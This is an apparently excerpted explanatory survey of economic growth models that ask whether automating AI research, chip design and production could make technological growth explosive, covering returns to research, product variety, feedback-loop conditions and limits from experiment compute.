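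Growth takes time to reach that rate. With r = 0.7, φ = 0.5 and software that doubles once a year at the moment of full automation, the doubling time falls to about six months after five years and to under five months after ten. These figures leave out any initial jump in the workforce, which would put growth above the steady rate at first. Whether r is 0.9 or 1.1 determines whether the long-run result is steady growth or a singularity, but the difference between 0.5 and 0.9 may matter more over the first several years.

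If companies stopped adding chips, growth would gradually slow in an economy with r below 1 but keep accelerating in one with r above 1. Whoever controls the chip supply can therefore slow AI progress by restricting it when r is below 1, but otherwise even a freeze on new chips would not be enough.

### Many weak copies and one strong researcher

All of these results assume L = C·A, which counts researchers but doesn't account for how good they are. Doubling efficiency therefore has the same effect as adding a second copy of every AI researcher, and enough copies of a weak system can replace any strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The growth model implies that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and most people who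 have worked in research would probably agree.

The objection can push the forecast in either direction. If the hard problems in AI research need an insight that no current system can produce, doubling the number of copies less than doubles the useful labour, and the loop is weaker than r implies. But research also produces more capable systems, which can make the loop stronger. Chan and colleagues point out that if numbers can't replace a genius, a head count understates the value of a system with a genius's abilities.

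A more general version of the condition allows for both possibilities. Cunningham and colleagues add the direct effect of existing ideas on new ones, φ, to an indirect effect that runs through the capabilities of AI systems. Setting L = C·A fixes the indirect effect at λ, because a 1 percent gain in A then always yields 1 percent more research labour. If that gain yielded only half a percent, r would have to exceed 2 for growth to accelerate. If it yielded 2 percent, an r above 0.5 would be enough. The threshold of 1 therefore depends on an assumption about how research labour responds to better software, and nobody has measured that response well.

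Tadepalli's own remedy is to divide research into tasks and separate the range of tasks AI can do from its efficiency at them, which leads to a two-part condition. Quality and quantity are still interchangeable within each task, which Tadepalli acknowledges but considers easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole.

There is also some doubt about which kind of efficiency A should measure. For a higher A to mean more researchers, A has to measure how efficiently AI systems run, since that determines how many copies a chip supports. But Cunningham and colleagues define A by the computing power needed to train a system to a given capability, and the published estimates of r for AI research that Chan and colleagues use also measure training efficiency. Cheaper training gives a laboratory a better system for the same money, but not necessarily more copies of it. Chan and colleagues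 treat the number of effective researchers as proportional to A even when A measures training efficiency, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

Whitfill and Wu claim only that explosive growth in A would bring explosive growth in the number of AI researchers. To conclude that intelligence would also grow explosively, they need the further assumption that intelligence rises without limit as effective training compute does.

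Replacing A with a direct measure of intelligence would raise a different problem, because intelligence has no natural unit. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings (the standard measure of playing strength) have risen roughly in a straight line. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen roughly exponentially. A singularity would appear on both scales, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. Acceleration short of a singularity might appear on only one. Efficiency avoids this problem because its scale is tied to the number of researchers a chip can run, which can be counted.

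## Models in which research spreads over more products

Second-wave models divide research among products instead of putting it all into one pool, as the models so far do. Economists call improving an existing product *vertical innovation* and adding a new one *horizontal innovation*. Within each product, φ = 1, and a larger population supports more research teams rather than larger ones.

The idea comes from a museum curator, Seabury Gilfillan, who wrote in 1935 about inventors who meet the same need in different ways. In one book he found 20 ways of doing what James Watt's "parallel motion" did for a piston rod, and in another he found 18 methods of contraception. Alwyn Young built *Growth Without Scale Effects* on this observation. A bigger market supports more solutions to the same problem, and each solution needs its own research to keep improving.

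### How entry keeps the growth rate constant

In Young's model, each firm makes one product for one period and then has to invest again. Let x be the factor by which the firm improves on the best earlier version, so x = 1.2 means a product that is 20 percent better. The improvement takes

f e^(μx)

units of labour up front, where f and μ are constants. The cost doesn't depend on how good the product already is, because every firm can build freely on the last version. Growth then stays constant for the following reasons.

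1. Raising quality by 1 percent raises the firm's up-front cost by μx percent and its sales by ε−1 percent, where ε measures how readily buyers switch between products. The firm does best when the two are equal, so it chooses x = (ε−1)/μ.
2. At that x, every product takes f e^(ε−1) units of labour up front. New firms enter as long as the profit from another product covers this cost.
3. If the population doubles, so does total spending. Firms enter until there are twice as many products and each sells as much as before.

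Total research has doubled, but research per product and x have not changed. This fits the pattern Jones found in the US data.

A larger population still raises income per person, because it increases the number of products. Output per person is proportional to q N^(1/(ε−1)), where q is the quality of the products and N is their number. With ε = 4, doubling the population produces a one-time increase of 26 percent in output per person. If the population keeps growing at 1 percent a year, the extra variety adds a third of a percentage point to annual growth.

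The result holds only if new products don't make further products cheaper to invent. Young also considers the case where they do, and the up-front cost falls in proportion to the number of products already on sale. Variety then grows faster when the population is larger, so the scale effect returns. He also concedes that a scale effect of exactly zero is a "knife-edge case", though the effect could be either positive or negative. In the 1995 working paper, he shows that extra variety might weaken the incentive to improve quality, in which case a bigger market would slow growth.

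Pietro Peretto independently developed a similar model at about the same time, in which firms are large enough to react to one another and knowledge spreads between them. Peter Howitt published another in 1999, in which both population and research keep growing. Free entry plays the same role in both models. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, credit a 1998 paper by Peretto with an example in which a tax on profits drives some firms out. The remaining firms sell more and profit per firm recovers, so the tax leaves long-run growth unchanged.

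### What AI researchers would do

Suppose AI takes over the up-front work in Young's model and cuts its cost, f, to a tenth. The formula for x does not include f, so products improve no faster than before. Ten times as many products become worth making, which produces a one-time 2.2-fold increase in output per person when ε = 4.

If the AI workforce doubled every ten months, the number of products would too, and the added variety would contribute about 28 percent a year to growth. That rate is extremely fast but steady, whereas growth in the single-pool model with φ = 1 keeps accelerating for as long as the workforce keeps doubling.

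Better software can also supply the extra researchers. Suppose that the products are components of AI software and the number of chips is fixed, so the number of components rises in proportion to software efficiency, A. Software efficiency then grows (ε−1)/(ε−2) times as fast as the quality of each component. With ε = 4, it grows 1.5 times as fast, and its growth rate is still constant. The growing number of components would be enough on its own to cause an explosion only if ε were 2 or less, meaning the components were poor substitutes for one another.

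AI could raise growth in Young's model by lowering μ, which reduces how much more research a large improvement takes than a small one. If μ fell by a tenth, products that had improved by 20 percent per period would improve by 33 percent. The growth rate therefore depends on which kind of research AI makes easier, while the number of AI researchers affects only the number of products.

All of this assumes that AI researchers spread over more products, as human researchers did. If they work on a fixed range of products, each additional copy raises research effort per product. With φ = 1 and the ordinary returns to parallel effort, λ, each product behaves like the fully endogenous economy described earlier, and growth becomes explosive once better software increases the supply of researchers.

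Human researchers spread over many products because an entrepreneur usually needs a product of their own, protected by a patent or a trade secret, to recover the cost of developing it. A company that runs its own AI researchers doesn't have to give each of them a separate product. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that AI models will presumably not be tempted to leave a leading laboratory and start a competitor. But the laboratories would still compete with one another, so a dozen AI workforces could each do much the same research.

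### The gains from a narrower range

In a 2025 working paper, "Endogenous Growth and Excess Variety", Philip Trammell asked why nobody has concentrated the work of human researchers if doing so makes growth explosive. He summarised the paper in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*. His argument has two steps.

The first concerns an economy with a constant population. In a second-wave model, such an economy grows exponentially without adding products. This wastes much of its potential unless larger quantities of the old products can substitute for new ones.

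The second step is to shrink the range of products. A constant number of researchers per product gives exponential growth, so a rising number gives faster than exponential growth. A country could raise that number without adding researchers by dropping some products and moving their teams to the ones that remain. The first step implies that the growing output of the remaining products would eventually make up for the lost variety.

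The table shows an example in which quality initially grows at 2 percent a year, its growth is proportional to research per product, and ε = 4. The last column converts faster growth into an equivalent permanent rise in income, assuming logarithmic utility (each doubling of income is worth the same) and a discount rate of 4 percent a year.

| Range cut to | Immediate change in output | New growth rate | Loss made up after | Worth as much as multiplying income by |
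|---|---|---|---|---|
| A half | −21% | 4% a year | 12 years | 1.3 |
| A tenth | −54% | 20% a year | 4.3 years | 42 |
| A hundredth | −78% | 200% a year | 9 months | more than 10^20 |

Larger cuts to the product range make up for the output they initially lose sooner than smaller ones do. Taken literally, the model implies that a country could reach infinite output in an arbitrarily short time by shrinking the range towards zero fast enough. Ordinary diminishing returns don't prevent this. With λ = 0.5, cutting the range to a hundredth of its size still makes up for the lost output within nine years, and deeper cuts do so sooner.

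Trammell accepts that the infinite result needs unrealistic assumptions. Products would have to be infinitely divisible into smaller ranges, and researchers would have to switch between them instantly. But the gains would still be enormous even with some friction in moving researchers, and a government could subsidise research on existing products to replace the lost profits from new ones. He argues that any country could have tried this, as could a single firm or charity.

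The current version of the paper is *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026). "Schumpeterian" refers to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who described growth as new products displacing old ones. The paper's main result is a finite welfare gain. Under standard assumptions, permanently shrinking product variety to early modern levels would raise welfare as much as a roughly hundredfold rise in the level of income. At the table's discount rate, that equals about 18 extra percentage points of annual growth forever, after subtracting the cost of the lost variety.

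This criticism is more damaging than the infinite result because it doesn't depend on what happens as the range approaches zero. People in the early modern period lived with that range of products, and it is hard to believe nobody noticed that returning to it would have been worth a hundredfold increase in income.

A defender could reject the first step and say that more of the old products can't replace new ones. Someone with plenty of candles may have little use for another thousand, however cheap, and want electric light instead. Trammell thinks such preferences could make the models work only if other assumptions were chosen in just the right way. As people tire of existing products, they will give up more and more of them for something new, so each increase in variety adds more to measured growth than the last. Growth would stay steady only if economies at first made each new product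 less efficiently than the one before.

### If no team can go much faster

Young's original model avoids the infinite result because its returns to research on any one product diminish severely. The labour a firm must invest up front rises exponentially with x, so x rises only with the logarithm of that labour. For a product that improves by 20 percent per period, with ε = 4, ten times the labour would make it 2.1 times as good in one period, a thousand times the labour 4 times as good, and a million times the labour 6.7 times as good.

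Shrinking the range of products still helps up to a point. Young shows that a planner would choose fewer products and faster improvement than the market does, because firms ignore how much each improvement helps the next generation of researchers. But the gains now take longer to offset the losses as the cuts get deeper. They take about 1.3 periods when the range is cut to a tenth of its size and about 2.7 when it is cut to a millionth, so shrinking the range can't make output infinite in an instant.

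Returns this weak also rule out a singularity from AI research. Ord's general test adds up the time needed for every small gain in A from today's level to infinity, and a singularity requires that total to be finite. If all the research stays on one product and better software keeps adding researchers, Young's cost function makes the total infinite. Growth still accelerates without limit, but more slowly than double-exponential growth.

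Trammell considers the extreme case, in which no number of researchers, human or automated, can improve a product faster than some maximum rate g. A closed software loop on fixed chips would then reach steady growth at g and stay there. An economy in which robots build more robots could do better. If the efficiency of a robot factory grows at g, the rate at which robots multiply also grows at g, so their number grows double-exponentially:

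K(t) = K0 exp[(s/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

Here K is the number of robots and s is its initial growth rate. If s is 10 percent a year and g is 2 percent, the number of robots would be growing 20 percent a year after 35 years and 100 percent a year after 115. This is explosive growth by the usual definition, but most people alive at the start would die before the growth rate reached 100 percent.

In his summary of the 2025 paper, Trammell wrote that a ceiling of this kind "doesn't seem so crazy", since perhaps no team could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. The 2026 version, however, calls severely diminishing returns "empirically questionable" and adds that assuming them almost rules out scale effects from the start. If extra researchers could hardly speed up work on any product, a growing research workforce would never have raised growth much, and economists would not need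 product variety to explain why growth did not rise.

In his article on parallelization, published later in 2026, Trammell again says that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes. The two positions are compatible. He thinks a shortage of researchers usually limited progress in the past, so a ceiling on teams can't explain why growth didn't accelerate, but the ceiling could start to matter once the number of AI researchers explodes. He also expects better tools to raise the ceiling, whereas g stays fixed in the extreme case.

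### If past research was badly organised

Another way to keep second-wave models is to accept the conclusion that explosive growth was possible all along. On this view, it didn't happen because each entrepreneur needed a patent or trade secret, so society spent its research effort on reinventing existing products and got only a slightly better choice of them.

Trammell's example of pencils gives this some everyday support. Pencils come in many brands, although few buyers use one to express their personality. He agrees that there may be far too many trivially different products. But a hundredfold loss is a much stronger claim, and he considers this response much less plausible than severely diminishing returns.

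If this were true, automated researchers could bring explosive growth by coordinating to work on a narrow range of products. They wouldn't need to copy themselves, build anything, or be smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of several generations ago. Computing power and r, which determined the outcome in the semi-endogenous model, would matter less than who directs the research.

Peretto's later work addresses the objection that φ = 1 is a knife-edge assumption, but it makes the objection about waste harder to answer. Trammell thinks that a 2018 paper by Peretto and a 2025 paper by Massari and Peretto produce steady growth without requiring φ to be exactly 1. But Tom Davidson noticed in 2021 that under most parameter values, growth in the 2018 model would head for a singularity if the range of products and the research effort were both fixed, as it does in a single-pool model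 with φ above 1. The growing range of products is what holds growth back. If AI researchers in such an economy stopped adding products, growth could explode even if their number did not increase.

### Replacing exhausted products

The best-known evidence against second-wave models comes from studies of single products and technologies. Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that sustaining the same percentage improvement takes more and more research, whereas in these models constant effort per product is enough.

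Aghion and colleagues reply that ideas for improving a single product can run out even if ideas across the economy do not. Makers of film cameras progressed from simple boxes to single-lens reflex cameras until there was little left to improve. Digital cameras then led to new work on sensors and image processing. A study that follows one product over its life would find falling research productivity, even if new products kept replacing exhausted ones across the economy.

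Their model separates research, which creates new products, from development, which improves existing ones. In their calibration to US data, a product can improve by about 4.4 percent a year for just over four years on average. Ideas for improving it then run out, and newer products eventually drive it from the market. Income per person grows 2 percent a year. Added variety contributes a third of a percentage point of that growth, and better quality contributes the rest. If population growth fell from 1 percent a year to zero, income growth would fall only to 1.78 percent, whereas in a semi-endogenous model it would gradually approach zero.

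The calibration chooses four parameters to match four targets, so its exact fit is not independent evidence for the model. The result depends mainly on the assumption that new products start at a constant fraction of the current average quality, 87 percent in the calibration. If every new product instead started at the same fixed quality, the gains from developing a product would disappear when it left the market, and the model would become semi-endogenous. Aghion and colleagues cite evidence that newer US manufacturing plants are more productive than earlier ones were. They also cite Laincz and Peretto (2006), who found that the number of US firms rises with population while research workers per firm stay roughly constant.

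Falling research productivity on individual products therefore doesn't refute second-wave models. To test those models, economists would need to know how much of an old product's progress its replacement inherits, and whether the cost of creating replacements rises over time.

The replacement model needs an added assumption to avoid Trammell's argument. After he and Jones pointed out the problem, Aghion and colleagues capped how fast any product can improve. They set the cap high enough that it doesn't bind in the market economy they describe, where doubling the number of developers on a product makes it improve 41 percent faster.

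This leaves room for AI to raise growth until products reach the limit. In the model, how fast products improve depends on the cost of development relative to the cost of inventing new products. If AI halved only the cost of development, growth would rise from 2 percent a year to about 6.4 percent, if the limit allowed it. If AI halved both costs, there would be twice as many products and growth would stay at 2 percent. If AI reduced only the cost of inventing new products, growth would fall, because more firms would enter and each would have less reason to improve what it sells. A 10 percent cut in that cost would lower growth by 0.43 percentage points.

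## When AI research is linked to the rest of the economy

In most of the models so far, the supply of chips was either fixed or grew at a rate set outside the model. In practice, companies buy chips with money they earn or raise from investors, and better technology makes the whole economy richer. This creates another feedback loop, in which new ideas raise output and part of the extra output pays for equipment that produces more ideas. The example of partial automation with φ = 1 already included this loop. It can make growth explosive even if r ≤ 1 for software research alone.

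### Ideas, output and equipment

Aghion and colleagues give a simple version of the loop in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. The set-up is the same as in that example, except that φ can be below 1 and ideas enter output (Y) with a power of their own:

Y ∝ A^θ K^α

dA/dt ∝ K^b A^φ

The exponent on ideas in output, θ, measures how strongly technology raises production. If θ = 1, doubling A doubles the output of the same workers and machines, and if θ = 0.5, it raises their output by 41 percent. The automated share of production is α (written as a in the earlier example with partial automation). The automated share of research is b, or that share multiplied by λ if research has diminishing returns to parallel effort.

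A constant fraction of output goes into new capital. Growth then leads to a singularity if

[θ/(1−α)] · [b/(1−φ)] > 1

The expression θ/(1−α) gives the long-run percentage increase in output and capital from a 1 percent improvement in ideas. Suppose that θ = 1 and α = 1/3. A 1 percent improvement in ideas raises output by 1 percent, which in time leads to 1 percent more capital. The extra capital raises output by another third of a percent, which leads to still more capital, and so on. The total increase is 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …, or 1.5 percent.

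The expression b/(1−φ) gives the percentage by which 1 percent more capital eventually raises the stock of ideas. If b = 0.2, 1 percent more capital raises the flow of new ideas by 0.2 percent. With φ = 0.5, the stock of ideas ends up 0.4 percent higher than it would have been. With φ = −1, new ideas become harder to find much faster, and the stock ends up only 0.1 percent higher. If machines do all the research, b equals λ and the expression equals r.

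Multiplying the two gives the strength of the whole loop, or "loop gain", a term Jones uses in his note on the condition. In the example with φ = 0.5, the loop gain is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. A 1 percent improvement in ideas leads to a further 0.6 percent, then 0.36 percent, and the effect dies out. If the loop gain is above 1, each round is larger than the last. At exactly 1, the economy grows at a steady exponential rate without population growth.

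Aghion and colleagues illustrate the condition with α = b = φ = 1/2. The loop gain is then

[θ/(1/2)] · [(1/2)/(1/2)] = 2θ

so growth explodes if θ is above 1/2. People still do half the work in both production and research, but the feedback through capital is strong enough to make up for them.

### Why the condition holds

The original proof, published in 2019, had an error in its last step. Trammell pointed this out and supplied a correct proof. In January 2026, Jones published a shorter proof that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro had produced a few weeks earlier. The condition did not change. The shorter proof measures capital and ideas on scales that remove their diminishing returns, and its logic can be set out in three steps.

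1. Let u = K^(1−α) and v = A^(1−φ). Ignoring wear and tear, du/dt is proportional to v^p, where p = θ/(1−φ), and dv/dt is proportional to u^m, where m = b/(1−α).
2. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that v^(p+1) ends up proportional to u^(m+1).
3. Substituting for u makes dv/dt proportional to v raised to the power m(p+1)/(m+1). That power is above 1 exactly when mp is above 1, and mp is the loop gain.

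Wear and tear doesn't move the threshold. It rises only in proportion to the capital stock, whereas the feedback rises faster than that.

The last step also gives the timing of the singularity. If technology grows 2 percent a year at the start and the economy has settled into its long-run pattern, it is 200 years away with α = b = φ = 1/2 and θ = 1. Lowering θ to 0.55, just above the threshold, makes it 2,000 years away.

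### How much automation is enough

As φ approaches 1, b/(1−φ) grows without limit. If machines do 1 percent of research (b = 0.01), the ratio is 0.1 at φ = 0.9, 1 at φ = 0.99 and 10 at φ = 0.999. The fully endogenous model, in which any automation of research is enough, is therefore the limiting case of the semi-endogenous condition.

The table shows the threshold for θ = 1 and λ = 1. The middle column assumes that capital contributes a third of production, close to its share of income in rich countries. The last column assumes that machines contribute the same share to research as to production.

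| φ | Share of research that machines must do if they do a third of production | Share they must do if it is the same in both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.7% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 7% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% |
| 0 | 67% | 50% |
| −1 | Not enough even at 100% | 67% |
| −2 | Not enough even at 100% | 75% |

The standard estimate for the economy as a whole, r = 1/3, corresponds to φ = −2 when λ = 1. On that estimate, automating research doesn't make growth explode unless machines also take over much more of production. A forecaster who believes φ is 0.9 would expect even a small amount of automated research to make growth explode, although the explosion might be centuries away.

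Automating production has a similar effect because it raises α, and θ/(1−α) grows without limit as α approaches 1. Natural resources would keep α slightly below 1 even if machines did all the work. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income going to natural resources below 5 percent. With α = 0.95 and θ = 1, a 1 percent improvement in ideas eventually raises output by 20 percent. Growth would then explode once machines did more than 15 percent of research, even with r = 1/3.

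The loop also depends on people reinvesting what they earn. Trammell and Korinek find that in an economy with automated production, saving cannot fall fast enough to prevent growth from accelerating, because the return on capital keeps rising. The exception is an economy in which people's willingness to postpone consumption falls quickly as they get richer.

### A network of research sectors

The model above has one stock of ideas, which improves everything at once. But AI progress depends on at least two kinds of technology, software and the chips it runs on, and different people develop them.

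In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and colleagues therefore build a semi-endogenous model with a network of research sectors. Progress or automation in one sector can make research in the others more productive. For example, better software yields more AI researchers, some of whom design better chips, which can run still more AI researchers. Davidson and colleagues call this the technological feedback loop. The economic feedback loop runs through output, as in the simpler model, because a richer economy can finance more research.

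The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how such loops combine. It shows how much a 1 percent improvement in one technology eventually adds to each technology.

| | Added by 1% better software | Added by 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Chips | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Neither technology can sustain its own improvement alone, since a 1 percent gain leads to only another 0.5 percent gain in the same technology, but each also improves the other. If software has just improved by 3 percent and chips by 2 percent, software then gains another 3.3 percent (0.5 × 3 + 0.9 × 2) and chips another 2.2 percent (0.4 × 3 + 0.5 × 2). Both gains are 10 percent larger than the previous ones, and the next will be 10 percent larger again.

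The factor of 1.1 is the table's "dominant eigenvalue", the number by which the whole system multiplies an improvement in each round once the sectors have settled into stable proportions. Growth explodes if it is above 1. In a full version of the table, output has its own row and column, so the dominant eigenvalue also measures the economic loop.

A link from one sector to another strengthens the feedback loop only if progress in the second sector also feeds back to the first. If better software did not improve chips, the 0.4 in the table would be zero and the dominant eigenvalue would fall to 0.5, even though better chips still helped software. Chip companies that use AI to design processors would therefore matter more to the long-run outcome than companies that only buy better processors to run AI.

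*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues on their research, also expresses the condition in dollars. Growth explodes when each dollar the economy spends on running AI models eventually returns more than a dollar in output. The spending can go to products, biomedical research or better AI.

### Where the 13 percent comes from

Using estimates of the returns to research from other studies, Davidson and colleagues calculate that, if automation is equally widespread in every sector, growth becomes explosive once AI does about 13 percent of the tasks that people used to do. This threshold is much lower than the one in the table for the single-technology model with φ = −2, where machines must do three-quarters of the work.

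A simplified calculation with round numbers shows why. Trammell and Korinek give figures for the efficiency of semiconductors that imply r ≈ 5, because efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the number of people doing semiconductor research. For software, take r = 1.2, as in an earlier example, and for research in the rest of the economy the standard 1/3. Labour's share of income is two-thirds. Now suppose that the effective workforce, people and AI together, doubles in every sector. In the long run:

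- software efficiency doubles 1.2 times;
- chip efficiency doubles 5 times;
- output doubles 1.5 times, once because of the larger workforce and half a time because of better technology, which lets the economy buy more chips.

The number of AI workers is the number of chips multiplied by chip efficiency and software efficiency, so it doubles 7.7 times. If AI does a share f of the tasks, the effective workforce then doubles another 7.7f times. The loop sustains itself when 7.7f is above 1, so f must be above 13 percent. The full model is more detailed, but in this simplified version the threshold is low because all three factors increase the number of AI workers at once, and chips account for most of the effect.

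The estimate for chips therefore deserves the most scrutiny. It attributes all of the industry's progress to the industry's own researchers. If advances in optics, materials and software contributed a large part, the return to chip research alone is lower than 5. Replacing 5 with 2 raises the threshold to 21 percent. Using 1/3 for both chips and software raises it to 46 percent.

Chips are also important when automation differs between sectors. In the column, Davidson and colleagues estimate that automating a task in hardware research, such as chip design, brings explosive growth closer by about ten times as much as automating a task in the production of final goods, such as customer service. The simplified calculation gives a ratio of five.

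Growth rises steeply as the economy approaches the threshold. In a simple feedback loop, a gain of one half doubles the original effect (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2), and a gain of nine-tenths multiplies it by ten. In the calibration by Davidson and colleagues, automating 8 percent of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate, and automating another 5 percentage points causes an explosion. An economist looking at growth figures halfway to the threshold would therefore see a moderate increase and could easily underestimate the effect of the next few percentage points of automation.

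Davidson and colleagues also simulate uneven automation, with parameters based on trends in AI progress. Without accounting for bottlenecks, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years if AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors.

In the same simplified arithmetic, fully automated software research has a loop gain equal to its r, and automating 5 percent of everything else adds 0.05 × (5 + 1.5), or about 0.33, most of it from chip research. If software's r is 1.2, the total is about 1.5, though software alone would already exceed the threshold of 1. If r is 0.7, the added automation raises the total to slightly above 1. The 5 percent therefore lowers the r that software needs from 1 to about 0.68. With a total so close to 1, however, the explosion would be very slow, and Davidson and colleagues warn that it may take many decades.

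The choice between fully endogenous and semi-endogenous models applies separately to each sector. With λ = 1, an r of 5 for chips means φ = 0.8, while an r of 1/3 for the wider economy means φ = −2. If φ were 1 in just one sector, its r would be infinite, and automating any share of its research would be enough for an explosion, provided that its discoveries increased the number of AI workers.

### When people still do some of the tasks

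The 13 percent figure depends on the assumption that tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form, which rules out bottlenecks. The history of automation gives a reason to doubt that assumption. Aghion and colleagues note that if it held, the automation of much of farming and manufacturing should have raised both growth and capital's share of income. Neither rose in the United States for most of the twentieth century.

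Two explanations would leave the 13 percent figure intact. New tasks for people may have appeared as quickly as machines took over old ones, a possibility that Aghion and colleagues discuss. Older machines, such as tractors, also differed from AI because they did not design better versions of themselves. A third explanation is that some of the tasks people still do are bottlenecks after all, which would undermine the figure.

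Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks are important in AI economics. As AI workers become more plentiful, each 1% increase in their number adds less to output, so the feedback weakens as growth continues. They call this "endogenous dampening".

The effect can be fast. Suppose that AI does 20 percent of the tasks, that σ = 0.5, and that each task starts with the same amount of effective work. At first, 1 percent more AI workers add 0.2 percent to output, which is above the 0.13 percent needed for an explosion. Once AI tasks receive twice as much work as human ones, the same increase adds only 0.11 percent, which is too little for an explosion. When they receive ten times as much, it adds 0.02 percent.

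Automating more tasks restores the feedback, because it moves AI workers from tasks where they are abundant to tasks where work is scarce. In this example, keeping the effect at 0.2 percent would require AI to do 71 percent of tasks by the time AI tasks receive ten times as much work as human ones, and 96 percent by the time they receive a hundred times as much. The share of tasks left to people has to shrink almost as fast as the amount of AI work on each task grows. If AI work per task doubled every ten months, the human share would eventually have to halve every ten months too.

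Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation of new tasks advances fast enough. This is a weaker claim than the 13 percent result, because with Cobb-Douglas tasks growth explodes even if automation stops at 14 percent. With bottlenecks, automation has to continue, and the outcome depends on whether AI can learn the remaining tasks quickly enough. They call their overall result a "statement about possibility" and name three things that could slow growth: tasks that stay with people, physical limits on building computing capacity, and the speed at which AI takes over new tasks.

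### Why automated research might not be enough

Trammell and Korinek are more cautious. They find that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth under a wide range of assumptions, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it without automated production. Korinek is also one of the four economists behind the network model, so the difference more likely reflects a change of assumptions than a dispute between rival camps.

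In the basic semi-endogenous version of Trammell and Korinek's argument, machines do all the research but people remain essential for making goods. Extra machinery cannot raise output for long without more workers to operate it. Output is therefore proportional to the level of technology, A, times the number of workers, and the stock of research machines grows with output. A 1 percent improvement in technology raises both output and the stock of research machines by 1 percent, which eventually improves technology by another r percent. Growth explodes only if r is above 1, and the standard estimate is 1/3.

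This economy already contains a loop from output to research, so the two conclusions differ because of the loop's strength, not its presence. The next table starts from Trammell and Korinek's assumptions and adds the network model's assumptions one at a time, using the simplified numbers from above. In every row, AI does all the research and none of the work that people do in production.

| Assumptions | Loop gain |
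|---|---|
| Research machines grow with output; r = 1/3; machinery cannot raise output for long | 0.33 |
| As above, but capital keeps contributing a third of production as it accumulates | 0.5 |
| As above, with separate research on chips and software that multiplies AI researchers, each with r = 1/3 | 1.17 |
| As above, with r = 5 for chips and 1.2 for software | 6.7 |

The gain passes 1 when better chips and software each multiply the number of researchers the economy can afford, even though r is still only 1/3 in every sector. Higher returns in the two AI sectors then raise the gain far above 1.

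Trammell and Korinek discuss most of these possibilities. They give the high returns in semiconductors and software as one reason why automated research might explode after all, and AI's ability to grow into larger systems as well as more numerous ones as another. Human researchers have separate brains that exchange information slowly, whereas a laboratory with more chips can build a bigger, closely connected system. This could raise λ above its value for people. A larger system might also be able to consider combinations of ideas that no person could keep in mind, which would make new ideas easier to find.

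On the other hand, they raise the possibility that research needs information that only economic activity can provide. A company learns how to improve a product partly by making and selling it, and future AI systems may need data on what people learn on the job. In that case, even a laboratory with a million virtual Einsteins would soon have to wait for data. The scarce input would grow with economic output rather than with computing power and software efficiency, so the first rows of the table would apply again. Whether AI research depends on such data is an empirical question, and perhaps the most important disagreement between the two sets of assumptions.

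Even in the cautious case, automated research raises the long-run growth rate of technology, from a third of a percent a year to half a percent if r = 1/3 and the population grows 1 percent a year. The temporary effect could be much larger. The United States spends less than 2 percent of GDP on information-processing equipment, so a tenfold increase would still leave more than four-fifths of GDP for everything else. Trammell and Korinek expect rapid progress while this investment is being made. During that time, researchers could develop the machines that automate production, which would make the acceleration permanent.

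Trammell has since taken a firmer position. In his July 2026 article on parallelization, he writes that automating research "will still probably produce a technological explosion". He adds that the usual estimates alone cannot establish this, because the outcome also depends on how quickly laboratories learn to use more researchers at once.

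## Limits that apply in every family: unautomated tasks, computing power and time

The software loop in the earlier sections needs only AI researchers and the chips that run them. Real laboratories also need chips for experiments, people for whatever AI can't yet do, and time to train each new system. Any of these three requirements can prevent a singularity, even when φ = 1, but the value of φ still determines how growth proceeds once a limit binds.

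### Computing power for experiments

Until now, C has stood for the chips that run AI researchers. Let E be the computing power that those researchers can use for experiments. Whitfill and Wu combine E with research labour, L, into a single measure of research effort, R:

R = [γ E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Effort R then replaces L in the idea production function, so dA/dt = δ R^λ A^φ. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much experiments matter relative to labour.

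The table shows what happens to effort if γ = 0.5 and labour multiplies while E stays fixed. Effort starts at 1.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | No ceiling |

With σ = 0, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get more chips. With σ = 0.5, extra researchers alone can at most double research effort. With σ at 1 or above, enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiments, though at σ = 1 it takes a hundred times the labour to raise effort tenfold.

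Whitfill and Wu derive a separate condition for explosive growth in each case, with all chips fixed. The last two columns give their conditions in the terms used here.

| σ | Condition for an explosion | Fully endogenous (φ = 1) | Semi-endogenous (φ below 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | Any positive λ is enough | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 | Any positive λ is enough | r > 1/(1−γ) |
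| Below 1 | φ > 1 | No explosion | No explosion |

At σ = 1, experiments weaken the feedback loop, but an explosion is still possible. In the semi-endogenous model with γ = 0.5, it requires r to be above 2 instead of above 1. In the fully endogenous model, the explosion still happens but takes longer. With λ = 0.5 and software improving at 69 percent a year, the singularity is 69 months away instead of 35.

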